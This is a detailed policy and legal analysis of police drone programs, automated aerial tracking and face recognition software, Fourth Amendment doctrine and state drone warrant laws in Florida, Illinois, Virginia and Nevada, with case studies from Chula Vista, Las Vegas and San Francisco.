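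Stanley replied on October 30 that Bry's description was "just not accurate," according to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026). He pointed to patrols, flights over protests and rallies, and logs that leave out the purpose of a flight. Skydio itself has described how Oklahoma City's police used its drones for additional "overwatch" at the state fair.

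*Curbs Needed on Police Drone Surveillance of Public Gatherings* (Stanley, 2024) argues that aerial surveillance can discourage people from assembling at all. The best evidence for that side comes from Los Angeles. On March 28, 2026, police flew first-responder drones over a "No Kings" rally from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m., although they did not order the crowd to leave until 5:30, according to DroneXL (2026). IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests* puts the number of flights at 32, or one every 13 minutes on average, which is often enough to keep a drone overhead the whole time. A police lieutenant said the department does not record unless a crime is occurring. If so, there may be little stored video of peaceful marchers, but the marchers had no way to know that at the time.

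Chula Vista's police department says it does not use DFR for patrol or general surveillance. But Wired found that police could not tie about one flight in ten to a specific call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Early in the pandemic, police used the drones to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments. Since February 2025, they have flown them during large events at the city's amphitheater.

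Bry is right that a program limited to emergency calls is much less intrusive than Baltimore's planes or Norfolk's plate readers, and most of Chula Vista's flights seem to fit his description. But his claim is weaker as a description of the technology. Skydio says its X10 drone, which Los Angeles police use, can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet away. At that range, a drone hovering over one emergency with a clear view in every direction could identify people across about 0.7 square miles. Police can use the same drone, dock and waiver just as easily for a burglary or a seven-hour rally, so whether a program stays limited to emergencies depends on local rules and on whoever decides to launch.

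### Decisions that move to software

In Chula Vista's early flights, an officer decided when to launch, where to fly, whom to watch and when to leave. Drone makers are automating parts of all four decisions. In *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take*, Lawrence (2026) reports Bry's view that more reliable, autonomous drones will let departments expand without adding an operator for each drone. Legal rules relevant to these decisions mostly assume that an officer had a reason and can explain it to a judge.

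| Decision | Legal rule that assumes human judgment | What products did by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | An emergency search requires an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone needs help | Skydio's docked drones could launch within seconds of a 911 call; in Chula Vista an officer still decided |
| Route | *Cook* restricts "purposeful" surveillance of a backyard | Docked drones could fly to a destination by themselves |
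| Whom to follow | Police need reasonable suspicion of a particular person before they stop that person | Software could track a moving target; officers partly steered in difficult chases |
| When to stop | An emergency search may go only as far as the emergency requires | Docked drones could return and land by themselves |

An automatic launch would not necessarily break the emergency rule. The test in *Case v. Montana* (2026) is objective, so a judge could look at what the caller said and conclude that anyone would have sent help. Problems arise when the software has less information than a person listening to the call would. Chula Vista's police used to log some calls as an "unknown problem," which could include a call in which the caller only screamed. Software that launches a drone based only on that label cannot distinguish such a call from a trivial one, though software that also analyzes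 the audio might.

Most drone flights over streets probably do not count as searches, so police have had to choose them carefully mainly because pilots were scarce. Once launching a drone takes no one's time, no legal limit will replace that practical one.

The route matters less under federal law, because *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) made an officer's purpose irrelevant. Under *Cook*, a drone that crosses a yard on its way to a car crash resembles a passing airliner more than a police stakeout. Chula Vista already has a docked drone that can launch, navigate and return without a pilot's help. When software picks the shortest path, nobody intends to watch the yards below. But if the camera records them and a detective searches the video a month later, police have decided to examine the yards only after the flight, and *Cook* does not clearly cover that situation.

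The decision about whom to follow affects individuals most. Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, but they do not generally need it to follow someone briefly in public. Reasonable suspicion means specific facts that connect a particular person to a crime, and it is a lower standard than probable cause. An officer who tails a man running from a burglary can tell a judge why. If software picks him out because he is moving quickly away from the address, the officer who stops him will need to know and defend that reason, since being followed by a drone is not evidence against him.

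Bry told The Verge that officers still had a suspect in mind. He said they flew "semi-manually" when chasing cars between tall buildings because Skydio's software was not yet as good as the best pilots, though he expected it to catch up. In August 2026, The Appeal described police drones as able to follow a single vehicle across an entire city.

Deciding when to stop watching may be the hardest part to automate well. When the teleoperator saw the man light a cigarette with the supposed gun, the main reason for watching him was gone. Software can easily respond to a low battery, but it has to understand the scene to recognize that an emergency has ended. Police could require an officer to approve each extra minute, but this safeguard only works if the officer is paying attention to that drone.

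Each flight is getting less of its operator's attention. According to TBPN Digest, one operator in San Francisco can control up to four of Skydio's drones at once. At that ratio, one officer could on average cover every call in Chula Vista, with nearly three drones in the air at any moment and a new one taking off about every six minutes. The officer would still be formally in charge of each flight, but would have only about six minutes per flight to decide whether to launch the drone, whom it should follow and when it should leave.

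## Software that follows and identifies people in aerial video

An officer who supervises four drones cannot watch four streams of video closely, so software increasingly has to pick out the people and vehicles. The same software can process stored video that no officer has watched. In Baltimore, an analyst clicked on one dot at a time and needed at least two hours to follow someone through one hour of images. Newer software can follow every vehicle in a drone's view at once, faster than the video plays.

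### From pixels to a name

*Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical system for following vehicles from a drone. The system performs the first three steps below, and identifying someone takes two more.

1. The software examines each frame of the video and draws a box around anything that resembles a vehicle. It gives each box a confidence score and discards the weakest ones.
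2. It links boxes from frame to frame into a track. It uses a vehicle's recent motion to predict its position in the next frame, then finds the box that best fits the prediction.
3. If a tree or a bridge hides the vehicle, the software keeps predicting its position for a short time. When a vehicle that fits reappears, the old track continues. Otherwise the software starts a new track, as if this were a different vehicle.
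4. Re-identification connects separate sightings, perhaps from another camera or another day. The software reduces each image to a list of numbers that describes its appearance, then finds the stored images with the most similar numbers.
5. Police attach a name by looking up a license plate, comparing a face with a photo database, or checking who lives at the address where the track ends.

Errors in the second step can attribute one driver's trip to another. In Chou and colleagues' tracker, every possible link between a track and a new box has a cost:

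cost = 0.5 × motion + 0.4 × appearance + 0.1 × overlap

Each term runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 1 for a very poor one. Motion measures how far the box is from the predicted position, appearance measures how different the vehicle looks, and overlap measures how little the predicted and actual boxes coincide. Suppose the software must choose between two boxes to continue a car's track. Box A scores 0.1 for motion, 0.05 for appearance and 0.2 for overlap, while box B scores 0.5, 0.15 and 0.6. The combined scores are 0.09 for A and 0.37 for B, so the software chooses A. But it accepts any combined score up to about 0.64, so if a truck hides the car in box A and box B contains a similar car that has just come into view, the software may attach B to the track. Engineers call this an identity switch, and from then on the track follows the wrong car.

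Police can also search with a written description instead of an image. Software trained on captioned pictures turns the description into the same kind of list of numbers and ranks stored images by how well they match. One plate-reader company offers searches such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). An officer can run this kind of search without a plate number or a named suspect.

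### How accurate the software is

Researchers test each task separately. They often score tracking with IDF1, which measures how consistently the software keeps the right identity on each person or vehicle throughout a video. *Tracking the Unstable* (2025) reports results on VisDrone2019, a collection of drone video. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) lists that video as filmed from 30 to 100 meters.

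*VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) reports on a re-identification contest in which ten teams matched people across drone and ground video. *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* (2026) compares two heights, and *Cross-modal Fuzzy Alignment Network for Text-Aerial Person Retrieval and A Large-scale Benchmark* (2026) tests searches by written description. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes FarSight, a system that recognizes people by combining face, gait and body shape. A U.S. intelligence research program supported FarSight.

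| Task | Source | Test material | Height or range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow vehicles in one video | Chou and colleagues | 20 videos from the UAVDT collection | Varied | IDF1 of 37.9% |
| Follow people and vehicles in one video | *Tracking the Unstable* | VisDrone2019 | 30–100 m | IDF1 of 61.4% |
| Match a person in drone video to ground video | Hambarde and colleagues | Collection of 371 people | 5.8–120 m | Right person ranked first 37.8% of the time |
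| Match a person between air and ground | *Rethinking Air-Ground Collaboration* | Air and ground images | 10 m and 15 m | Right person ranked first 36.0% and 15.9% of the time |
| Find a person from a written description | *Cross-modal Fuzzy Alignment Network* | 1,000 people | Varied | Right person ranked first 47.2% of the time |
| Identify a person by face, gait and body | *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* | 424 people, plus 679 others as decoys | Up to 1,000 m, some from drones | Missed 32% at a 1% false-positive rate |

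Tracks break easily when something blocks the view. In Chou and colleagues' examples, four vehicles kept their identities after passing behind a tree, a van, a traffic sign and the roof of a toll station, but a vehicle hidden for 50 frames was labeled as a new one when it reappeared. This happened because the tracker deletes a track after 30 missed frames, or one second at 30 frames per second. Keeping tracks longer would save some of them but would also give the software more chances to pick the wrong car. On a street with many trees, someone would have to join the pieces of a track, as Baltimore's analysts did.

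Recognizing a person again from the air is harder, especially from high up. In the contest, the average score for matching drone video to ground video fell by almost half between the lowest and highest flights. Matching was also worse from directly overhead than from a slanted angle. Chula Vista's drones fly at 200 to 300 feet (about 60 to 90 meters), and the tests suggest that matching is already difficult at that height. But much of the problem is that a distant person fills few pixels, so the powerful zoom lenses on police drones could make up for some of the height.

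The contest's result for the opposite search is more worrying for privacy. When teams used ground video of a person to find that person in drone video, the best system's first choice was right 69.7% of the time. This search was probably easier because each person appeared in many drone clips, and finding any one of them counted. It is also closer to what police would do if they had a shop's footage of a suspect and an archive of drone video.

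Face recognition used to fail badly on drone video. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* describes one older system that was 99% accurate on an ordinary set of photos but 5% accurate on covert drone video. A newer system, FarSight, does much better. In a 2025 test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it missed 32% of the people it should have found, while two commercial systems missed 53% and 66%. But FarSight is slow. With eight graphics processors, it handled about seven frames of high-definition video a second, so a 16-minute flight filmed at 30 frames a second would take more than an hour to process.

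These are mostly academic systems, and police products might be better or worse. The software is also improving quickly, so a legal rule that relies on its inaccuracy may not last long. On a harder test than NIST's, an earlier version of FarSight missed 79% of people and the 2025 version missed 45%.

### Searching a whole city

Even accurate software can produce many false matches when police search a large crowd. Suppose a city's drones film 100,000 different people in a week, and police compare all of them with a list of 560 wanted people, ten of whom appear in the video. At FarSight's error rates in the NIST test, the software would find about seven of the ten. It would also wrongly match 1% of the other 99,990 people, or about 1,000, so only one alert in roughly 150 would be right.

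The number of false matches depends on the length of the list as well as the size of the crowd. The lists in the NIST test held about 560 people each. If each person on a list accounts for an equal share of the false matches, a search for one suspect would produce about 1/560 as many.

| What police search for | People in the video | Expected correct matches | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
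| 560 wanted people, across the city for a week | 100,000 | 6.8 | 1,000 |
| One suspect, across the city for a week | 100,000 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| One suspect, near the crime for an hour | 200 | 0.7 | 0.004 |

These figures are rough. Relatives and lookalikes cause a disproportionate number of errors, and drone video may be harder to match than the test's mix of ground and aerial video. The table also assumes that the suspect is in the video; if not, every match is false. Police could require a closer match before the software sends an alert, but the software would then miss more of the people they want.

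The difference between the rows is still large enough to matter legally. Limiting a search to one suspect, one place and one hour protects everyone else's privacy and makes a match much more likely to be right.

### Flock's flying plate readers

The license plate reader (LPR) is the clearest example of this kind of software being sold for police drones. Rahul Sidhu, Flock Safety's vice president of aviation, told potential police customers that its drones "are flying LPR cameras as well." EFF, which reported the remark in 2025, found that the feature was available on Flock's drones but not running on all of them. Police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to turn it on. EFF warned that city officials who approve a drone may not realize they are also approving a plate reader. Flock declined to answer EFF's questions.

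Norfolk's fixed plate readers photograph a car only when it drives past, but a plate reader on a drone flying to a call could also record cars parked outside homes, clinics and places of worship. The drone's camera needs a slanted view because license plates are nearly vertical and can't be read from straight above. Chula Vista's rule that the camera should face the horizon on the way back protects backyards but gives the camera roughly the angle it needs to read plates, although distant ones might be too small.

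Some of the other capabilities that worry critics are already in use, while others are still plans or sales claims.

| Capability | Evidence of use or testing | Plans and claims |
|---|---|---|
| Read plates from a drone | Flock offered the feature, and one department planned to use it | Flock has described wanting to link plate scans to more information about a car's owner |
| Follow a person or vehicle automatically | Researchers have published test scores, and Skydio's software can track a moving target | Skydio's chief executive expects its software to match the best pilots in difficult chases |
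| Search stored video for a person or object | Chicago police used such software with street cameras to trace suspects back from a reported attack | Flock's planned Nova platform would combine drone footage with other public and private data, according to Criminal Legal News |
| Identify a person at long range | FarSight found 68% of people in the NIST test | Skydio says its X10 drone can identify a person from more than 2,500 feet |

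The Chicago example comes from *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*, an article by the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson. The example shows that police can search recorded video from many cameras. Doing the same with drone video would require software that works despite a moving camera and long gaps between flights.

### Whether the analysis is a separate search

If police recorded a video lawfully, they may not need further permission to analyze it with software. Ferguson writes that no federal or state law regulates video analytics in general, although some places restrict face recognition or plate readers. The EU has rules specifically for biometric identification.

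American courts have said little about software that follows and identifies people in aerial video, though the Congressional Research Service notes warnings from some judges. In a pole camera case, one appeals court suggested that the result could be different if police combined cameras with face recognition, automated tracking or AI. A trial judge wrote that AI-enhanced plate readers could become too intrusive "at some point" and asked when that would be.

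The argument that analysis is not a search rests on the fact that the software captures nothing the camera had not already captured. Officers who may record a street may presumably watch the recording as often as they like and write down every car they see. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court found no constitutional problem with police "augmenting the sensory faculties bestowed upon them at birth" with a beeper. The argument is strong for a short video of one incident, in which software might find three red cars that an officer could have found in a few minutes. It is weaker for an archive that no police department could afford to have officers watch, because Justice Samuel Alito emphasized the cost of surveillance in *United States v. Jones* (2012).

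Ferguson makes the opposite argument, mainly about crime centers that connect hundreds or thousands of street cameras. He compares an officer watching video of a man in a red shirt walking down a street with software that processes the same video. The software records the man's clothing, direction and location, does the same for everyone else, and keeps the results for weeks. Ferguson points out that the older cases assumed a human observer, a single tool, a limited period and an identifiable moment when the search happened. None of these assumptions fits software that runs all the time. He concludes that running it across a city is a search even if no officer has queried it.

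Part of Ferguson's argument depends on a doubtful description of object recognition as a search through stored pictures that people have labeled. A trained detector does not normally consult those pictures when it runs. The one that Chou and colleagues used consists of about 3 million learned numbers, which it applies to each new frame. Recognizing a bicycle therefore does not show that the software has searched anything in a legally important sense.

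Ferguson's better argument is that the software turns hours of video that nobody would have watched into an index of who was where, which anyone with access can search in seconds. A Cato Institute (2016) article about Baltimore's planes called this kind of surveillance "pre-search," because the government records everything first and decides later what to look for. The argument has more support now than when Ferguson wrote, because the Court in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) counted the whole database and not only the hours police obtained. It still does not cover surveillance from just one flight, and it needs an exception for harmless uses, such as counting cars for a traffic study.

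### Regulating what police look up

A third approach leaves recording and indexing alone and regulates what officers learn from them. Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that the size of a search should depend mainly on the filter police apply to the data. He would measure a search by the information its results expose to a human, directly or by implication, rather than by how much data the software scanned. The Fourth Circuit's ruling against Baltimore's planes also treated access to the data as the search.

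Under Kerr's test, software that indexed a month of drone video would expose nothing until it showed someone the results. A request for red cars near a bank between 2 and 3 p.m. would expose a little, and a request for every trip by one car would expose much more. The test also covers information exposed "by implication." If police check whether any member of a union attended a rally and the software finds nobody, they have still learned something about every member.

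Kerr's test would also help police answer the objection, now before the Fourth Circuit in *Chatrie*, that Google had to check all its users to find 19. On his view, a court would focus on what the results revealed about people, not on how many accounts the computer checked.

Courts may well find this approach easiest to adopt, because it resembles existing rules about opening records and gives a judge something specific to authorize. But it would let police keep the archive without limit, as one reading of the Baltimore ruling does. The test also depends on human observation, which automation can postpone. If software picks out a man and sends a drone after him before any officer looks at the screen, it is unclear when the search begins. A court could treat the recorded pursuit as exposed once officers can view it, but that would stretch the meaning of human observation.

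Ferguson argues that police should not be able to avoid constitutional limits by programming their surveillance in advance. He imagines police setting alerts for the license plates of Supreme Court justices and learning when one visits a cancer clinic. Kerr's test would presumably cover that alert once an officer read it.

A rule limited to face recognition and license plate readers would miss much of this tracking. Just Security's *Preventing an Aerial Panopticon Over American Cities* points out that once someone has identified a person on the ground, an aircraft can follow that person in low resolution. Baltimore's planes did this using images that showed neither faces nor license plates.

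### What a warrant would have to specify

Ferguson doubts that warrants can solve the problem, because the software has already processed everyone by the time police can describe a suspect to a judge. He compares this to putting a GPS tracker on every car and then getting a warrant to look at one. He is probably right that a later warrant comes too late if indexing the footage is itself a search. But if only the lookup counts as a search, police can ask for a much narrower warrant.

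To satisfy the requirements of probable cause and particularity, a warrant to analyze stored aerial video would probably have to state:

- the crime, and the facts that suggest the video shows evidence of it;
- which flights or cameras police may use, over what area and for which hours;
- where the search starts, such as with a plate, a photograph, a written description or everyone at the scene;
- whether the software may only follow someone within one video, or may also look for them in others;
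- how far forward and backward in time police may follow a track;
- how many possible matches the software may return, and how officers must check them;
- whether police must return to the judge before they identify anyone, and when they must delete the other results.

The limit on matches determines how many uninvolved people police will examine. In the test of written descriptions, the right person was among the top ten results 74% of the time. A warrant covering ten different people would expose at least nine who had nothing to do with the crime. The descriptions averaged 39 words, which is more than many witnesses could provide, so a real search might need a longer list to find the right person.

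Warrants don't work for alerts about unusual behavior, because police have no suspect until the software sends an alert. Ferguson considers whether courts might judge such a system by its overall reasonableness, as they do with bag checks at stadiums, weighing the public benefit, the loss of privacy and how well the system worked. He thinks this approach would not suit a crime center, because the center's main purpose is to investigate crime. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's comparison of Baltimore's surveillance planes to roadside checkpoints had the same problem, since the planes were also meant mainly for investigating crime.

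### When an alert can justify a stop

Police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone, and whether a software alert is enough depends on what it reports and how reliable it is.

An accurate license plate match gives police the strongest grounds for a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed an officer to stop a truck because its registered owner had a revoked license and was probably driving. A match with a list of stolen cars should usually justify a stop too. But in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a plate reader had misread one digit, and officers stopped Denise Green at gunpoint. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a jury could find the stop unlawful because the officers had not checked the plate. A drone pilot with a zoom lens can often check a plate in seconds.

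A match based on someone's appearance is weaker evidence. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for purse thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been, after face recognition software matched him to security video. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of a 2025 book by Kerr, opens with the case. In the citywide example above, only about one alert in 150 would be correct, so an alert by itself should not justify even a brief stop. A match from a narrow search near the crime could reasonably count for more.

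Courts already have a way to evaluate alerts from drug dogs, which, like software, cannot testify. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained dog's alert can supply probable cause, but that a defendant may challenge the dog's training and performance. A defendant could challenge software in the same way. The useful evidence would be the software's error rate on similar video, taken from a similar height, with a similar number of people in the search. Its average error rate on clear photographs taken at ground level would be a poor guide to its accuracy on video from a drone at 300 feet.

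Alerts about unusual behavior are the weakest kind. Ferguson objects that programmers choose the pattern long before anyone matches it, so the alert reflects a general theory of what looks suspicious. Software might mistake a football game for a fight. When researchers asked several AI models whether home security videos showed a crime and whether to call the police, the answers were inconsistent. Those models are now well out of date, and newer ones may agree more often but still be wrong.

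*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes a hypothetical algorithm that flags someone for buying fertilizer and a large truck and emailing an address in Lebanon. A government agent searches the person's bank records, purchases and contacts, and learns that the person is a farmer who had emailed an uncle for advice. Drone software might similarly flag a car that circles a bank three times before closing time. The driver could be planning a robbery or looking for a parking space. An officer could reasonably respond to the alert by watching the live video, and then rely on what the driver does next to justify a stop. If the officer instead looks up a month of the driver's past trips, that is a much larger intrusion, and it happens before anyone has established that the driver did anything suspicious.

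## State and local laws on police drones

At least half a dozen states require a warrant for some police drone flights, according to EFF. Florida, Illinois, Virginia and Nevada restrict when police may fly drones, in much more detail than the Fourth Amendment does. Of these four, only Illinois does much to limit how police use the video afterward, which is when most automated tracking would happen.

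### Four warrant laws

Florida, Illinois and Virginia ban police drone use by default. Under the Florida Statutes' *Searches and seizure using a drone* (2026), police may not use a drone "to gather evidence or other information" without a warrant or another exception. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Freedom from Drone Surveillance Act*, which legislators amended heavily in 2023, has nearly the same rule. The Code of Virginia's *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by public bodies; search warrant required* bans the flight itself, even if police are not gathering information. These bans apply over public streets as well as backyards, so they protect people in places where the Fourth Amendment may not.

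*Chapter 493* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2026) allows police to fly a drone for any lawful purpose. They need a warrant only to gather information within a home's curtilage or in another place where someone has a reasonable expectation of privacy.

| | Florida | Illinois | Virginia | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where police need a warrant | Everywhere | Everywhere | Everywhere | Curtilage and other private places |
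| Longest warrant | No limit in the drone law | 45 days, renewable | No limit in the drone law | 10 days, renewable |
| Main emergency exceptions | Reasonable suspicion that police must act quickly to prevent danger to life, serious property damage, an escape or the loss of evidence | Similar, but not for property damage; 48 hours at most, with a report to the prosecutor within 24 | Immediate danger to a person; hot pursuit | Probable cause of a crime plus an emergency; or an imminent threat to life, with a sworn statement to a court |
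| Time limit on keeping video | None | 30 days for most flights, 24 hours for public events; longer for evidence | None | None |
| Face recognition | No rule in the drone law | Banned, except in emergencies and for certain terrorist threats | No rule in the drone law | No rule in the drone law |
| Regular public reports | None | Yearly | None | None for police |
| Evidence from an illegal flight | Inadmissible in state criminal cases | Presumed inadmissible | Inadmissible in criminal and civil cases | Inadmissible, and police may not use it to justify an investigation |
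| Other remedies | Lawsuits by people affected | Lawsuits by the attorney general; police can lose the use of drones | None in the drone law | Trespass suits over some repeated low flights |

None of these laws would have stopped Baltimore's planes, which had pilots on board.

Another part of Florida's law rejects the reasoning of *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) for drones. It bars government agencies and private individuals from using a drone to record someone on private property in order to watch them, if this violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. The law presumes this expectation when nobody could lawfully see the person from the ground, even if a drone could. A Florida resident with a tall fence therefore does not have to show that aircraft rarely fly overhead, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's test in *Florida v. Riley* (1989) would require.

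Virginia's evidence rule would have helped the Maxons in Michigan, whose township used drone pictures to seek a cleanup order. The rule covers civil cases, and Virginia's warrant requirement binds officials who enforce regulations as well as police. Florida's evidence rule covers only criminal prosecutions, though residents there could sue over the flight. In Illinois, prosecutors can still rely on the good-faith exception, which the other three laws do not mention.

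Illinois has the most unusual remedy. Its attorney general can investigate a police department and sue it. If a court finds that the department has repeatedly broken the law, the department must stop using drones under the exceptions for at least six months. The remedy can work even if no resident notices a drone, whereas the need to notice one was a serious obstacle in the Sonoma County cases, but it requires an attorney general who wants to pursue the police.

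The states also treat crowds differently. Illinois police may monitor parades, concerts and food festivals hosted by the state or a local government if they post notices beforehand, but this exception does not cover political protests. Florida police may fly over any crowd of 50 or more, including a protest, if the agency's head authorizes it in writing and the agency has written its own policy on storing the video and protecting people's rights.

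### Las Vegas and the emergency exception

The Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department has one of the busiest drone programs in the country. Assistant Sheriff Dori Koren said it flew "ten thousand missions" in 2025, according to Horwath's *Photos*, a newspaper story about the department's new operations center. KTNV's *Las Vegas police expand drone program with new operation center* gave a similar figure. The department's own slides, Lieutenant Dan Saggiomo's *Drone as First Responder*, list 10,564 flights in 2025 but only 8,874 missions, because some missions took more than one flight. The drones spent 2,496 hours in the air, or about 14 minutes per flight.

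The program's monthly deployments rose from 345 in May 2025 to 2,270 in April 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Vegas police are filling the sky with camera-equipped drones*, which used the department's published data. The April total is about 76 a day. Saggiomo's slides give the docked drones' coverage as roughly 130 square miles, so the average square mile gets about 0.6 flights a day, four times the recent rate in Chula Vista.

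The Nevada Independent reports that the department considers these flights exempt from the warrant rule because they respond to emergencies. The department declined to comment. Brent Skorup, a legal scholar at the Cato Institute, told the newspaper that the police were acting within the law. He reasoned that people who call 911 are clearly in distress, since "they didn't call the non-emergency line."

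This defense is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. The program's manager, Steven Oscar, told Horwath that people can get an instant response by calling either 911 or 311, the non-emergency line. Nevada's law also has no general exception for 911 calls. One emergency exception requires probable cause that someone has committed, is committing or is about to commit a crime, which a vague call may not establish. Another covers an imminent threat to someone's life and safety, but police must then file a sworn statement with a court within two business days. If police had relied on that exception for half of their deployments in April, they would have needed to file about 38 statements a day. Saggiomo's slides give totals for flights, missions and hours, but not for sworn statements.

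The police's better argument is that most of these flights may not need an exception. Nevada's law covers only flights "for the purpose of gathering evidence or other information" in a private place, although The Nevada Independent describes it as a ban on flying over yards without a warrant. A drone that crosses 50 backyards on its way to a robbery in a parking lot is not flying for that purpose, even if its camera records the yards. The exceptions matter mainly when police want to look into a yard, and some of those flights are easy to justify. Koren told Horwath that a thermal camera had found a missing 9-year-old in someone else's backyard, which Nevada's search-and-rescue exception plainly allows.

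The emergency exception may not have negated Nevada's warrant rule, because the rule covered little to begin with. This is hard to check because the department publishes the time and path of each flight, but these do not show which exception police relied on, if any. Koren says that every flight has "a legitimate public safety purpose" and that the department logs and audits it. Illinois requires police to report every year how often they flew under each exception, along with the date, place and reason for each flight and whether they recorded video. Similar reports from Las Vegas would answer much of this question. However, there appears to be no published evidence that the Illinois reports have changed how police there use drones.

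How the department can use its drone video may matter more than the flights. A foundation connected to the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz donated more than $2.4 million for a five-year subscription to Flock Safety's Nova platform and a tool called FreeForm, according to The Nevada Independent. Nova combines data such as license plates, Social Security numbers and credit scores, and officers can use FreeForm to search drone footage by keyword. Horowitz's firm has invested in both Flock and Skydio, which makes the drones. The money went through a nonprofit, so the public had no say in the purchase.

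The operations center also uses license plate readers and face recognition, according to Saggiomo, and monitors social media about public assemblies. Nevada's drone law does not require a warrant to combine these tools with video from a lawful flight.

### Virginia and Florida make room for first-responder drones

Virginia has expanded the exceptions to its warrant requirement for drones in the last two years. A 2025 law let civilian employees of police agencies fly drones under some existing exceptions, such as the one for photographing a crash, according to VPAP's *Unmanned aircraft systems; use by public bodies, certain employees* (2025). In April 2026, legislators added an exception for enforcing wetlands and erosion rules, according to LegiList's *Unmanned aircraft systems; use by public bodies, search warrant required, exceptions* (2026).

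House Bill 1219, which is waiting for a second vote, would make a larger change. It would let police send a drone to emergency calls to give officers a live view of the scene. While an officer was on the way to a call, police could also survey public property from the air for "locating and identifying any persons of interest," according to the Virginia Department of Juvenile Justice's *2026 General Assembly Legislative Update* (2026). The exception does not specify how police may identify those people, so it would allow software that matches clothing, vehicles or faces, unless another law forbids it.

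The bill passed the House 97–0 and the Senate 40–0, according to PRIA's *Use of unmanned aircraft systems by law-enforcement officers; search warrants; model policy*. But the new exceptions will take effect only if the legislature passes them again in 2027. The state also had to write a model drone policy by December 1, 2026.

The Newport News Police Department in Virginia already has a first-responder drone program. Police can presumably justify many of these flights under the existing exception for immediate danger. That exception would not cover an ordinary call about a parked car, which may be why police wanted the bill.

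In 2026 the Florida legislature created a Drone as First Responder Grant Program, which offers each agency up to $250,000. The legislature put the program in the same statute that bans police from gathering information with drones, and did not add a limit on how long agencies may keep the video.

### San Francisco's ballot measure and state approval

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires elected local officials to approve "military equipment," a category that includes drones, before a police department acquires it, as LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* explains. The officials must consider whether a cheaper alternative would work and whether the proposed policy protects civil rights. The law also covers donated equipment, so California police could not have avoided a public vote the way Las Vegas did.

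San Francisco voters approved Proposition E in March 2024. Police say it requires them to use drones and exempts those drones from the city's surveillance ordinance. But a city measure cannot override state law. A week before the vote, the police department's policy manager, Asja Steeves, warned colleagues in an email that "Prop. E does not supersede state law," according to Broke-Ass Stuart, a local news site.

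The San Francisco Police Department acquired six drones on May 1 without the approval that AB 481 requires. According to AFSC's *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones*, the department admitted this in July in answers to a member of the Board of Supervisors. By then, the department's *Phase One UAS Deployment* (2024) had already given its tactical unit flying instructions. The supervisors later approved the drones, and the department kept flying them.

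San Francisco's supervisors allowed police to use drones for specified purposes, such as chasing suspects in cars and monitoring crimes in real time. The police department's proposed order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2026), is much broader. It authorizes drones for "legitimate law enforcement purposes" and treats each drone as an extension of the officer flying it. That seems to cover almost anything police do, including patrolling a quiet street.

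Proposition E requires police to consult the community before the Police Commission, the civilian body that approves such orders, can consider a new policy. Police Chief Derrick Lew waived that step on June 30 in the letter *DGO 10.12* (2026). On September 1, the city's public defender urged the commission to reject the draft in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026). The ACLU of Northern California and 13 other groups joined the public defender's letter, according to 48 Hills, another local news site. They argued that the order would unlawfully expand drone use and discourage protest, and that its data retention rules were weak.

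The San Francisco Police Department (2026) defended the draft in written replies to the city's police accountability agency. It called drones in public airspace "extensions of their own eyes" and said they generally do not violate the Fourth Amendment. That is a fair summary of *Ciraolo*, but in California, *People v. Cook* (1985) is stricter about backyards. The comparison to an officer's eyes also leaves out that drones can record searchable video.

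San Francisco's police accountability agency recommended asking privacy groups how long police should keep footage of the public. The police department refused, citing Proposition E. The city's general drone policy does not resolve the question, because its restrictions exclude lawful police use.

The commission resisted approving the order in September, and the order was still a proposal on September 28. That day, Lipton and Hussain (2026) warned in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the order could lead to general surveillance of the city. They also wrote that the department had expanded its drone program beyond its written policy.

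A stricter order would still depend on the city's willingness to follow it. New York's police had promised not to fly drones over private property without a warrant, according to EFF, but Mayor Eric Adams then announced that police would use drones to check on backyard parties over Labor Day.

### Searching the video later

The drone laws of Florida, Virginia and Nevada do little to stop police from searching drone video for investigations unrelated to the original flight. For example, a drone might go to a 911 call about a fight and record the whole block for 15 minutes. Three weeks later, a detective investigating a burglary could use software to find every red pickup truck in the month's drone video, then follow one of them from flight to flight. The laws restrict using a drone, or gathering information with one, and the detective is doing neither. If the original flight was lawful, the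 later search probably is too.

A defendant could argue that an exception allowing drone flights for one purpose does not allow police to use them for another. This argument is strongest in Illinois, where the exception for 911 calls applies only if the "sole purpose" of the flight is to find victims, help them, or coordinate the emergency response. Police who want a drone to look for an attacker have to use a different exception, such as the one for preventing a suspect's imminent escape, and then report the flight to the local prosecutor. If a department routinely searches video from 911 flights for suspects in other cases, a judge might doubt that the sole purpose of those flights was to help victims.

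Illinois also requires police to delete most drone video within 30 days and bars them from running face recognition on it except in an emergency or when federal officials have identified a terrorist threat. Neither rule would stop police from searching three weeks of video for a particular truck. The law does not restrict searching by license plate, clothing or written description.

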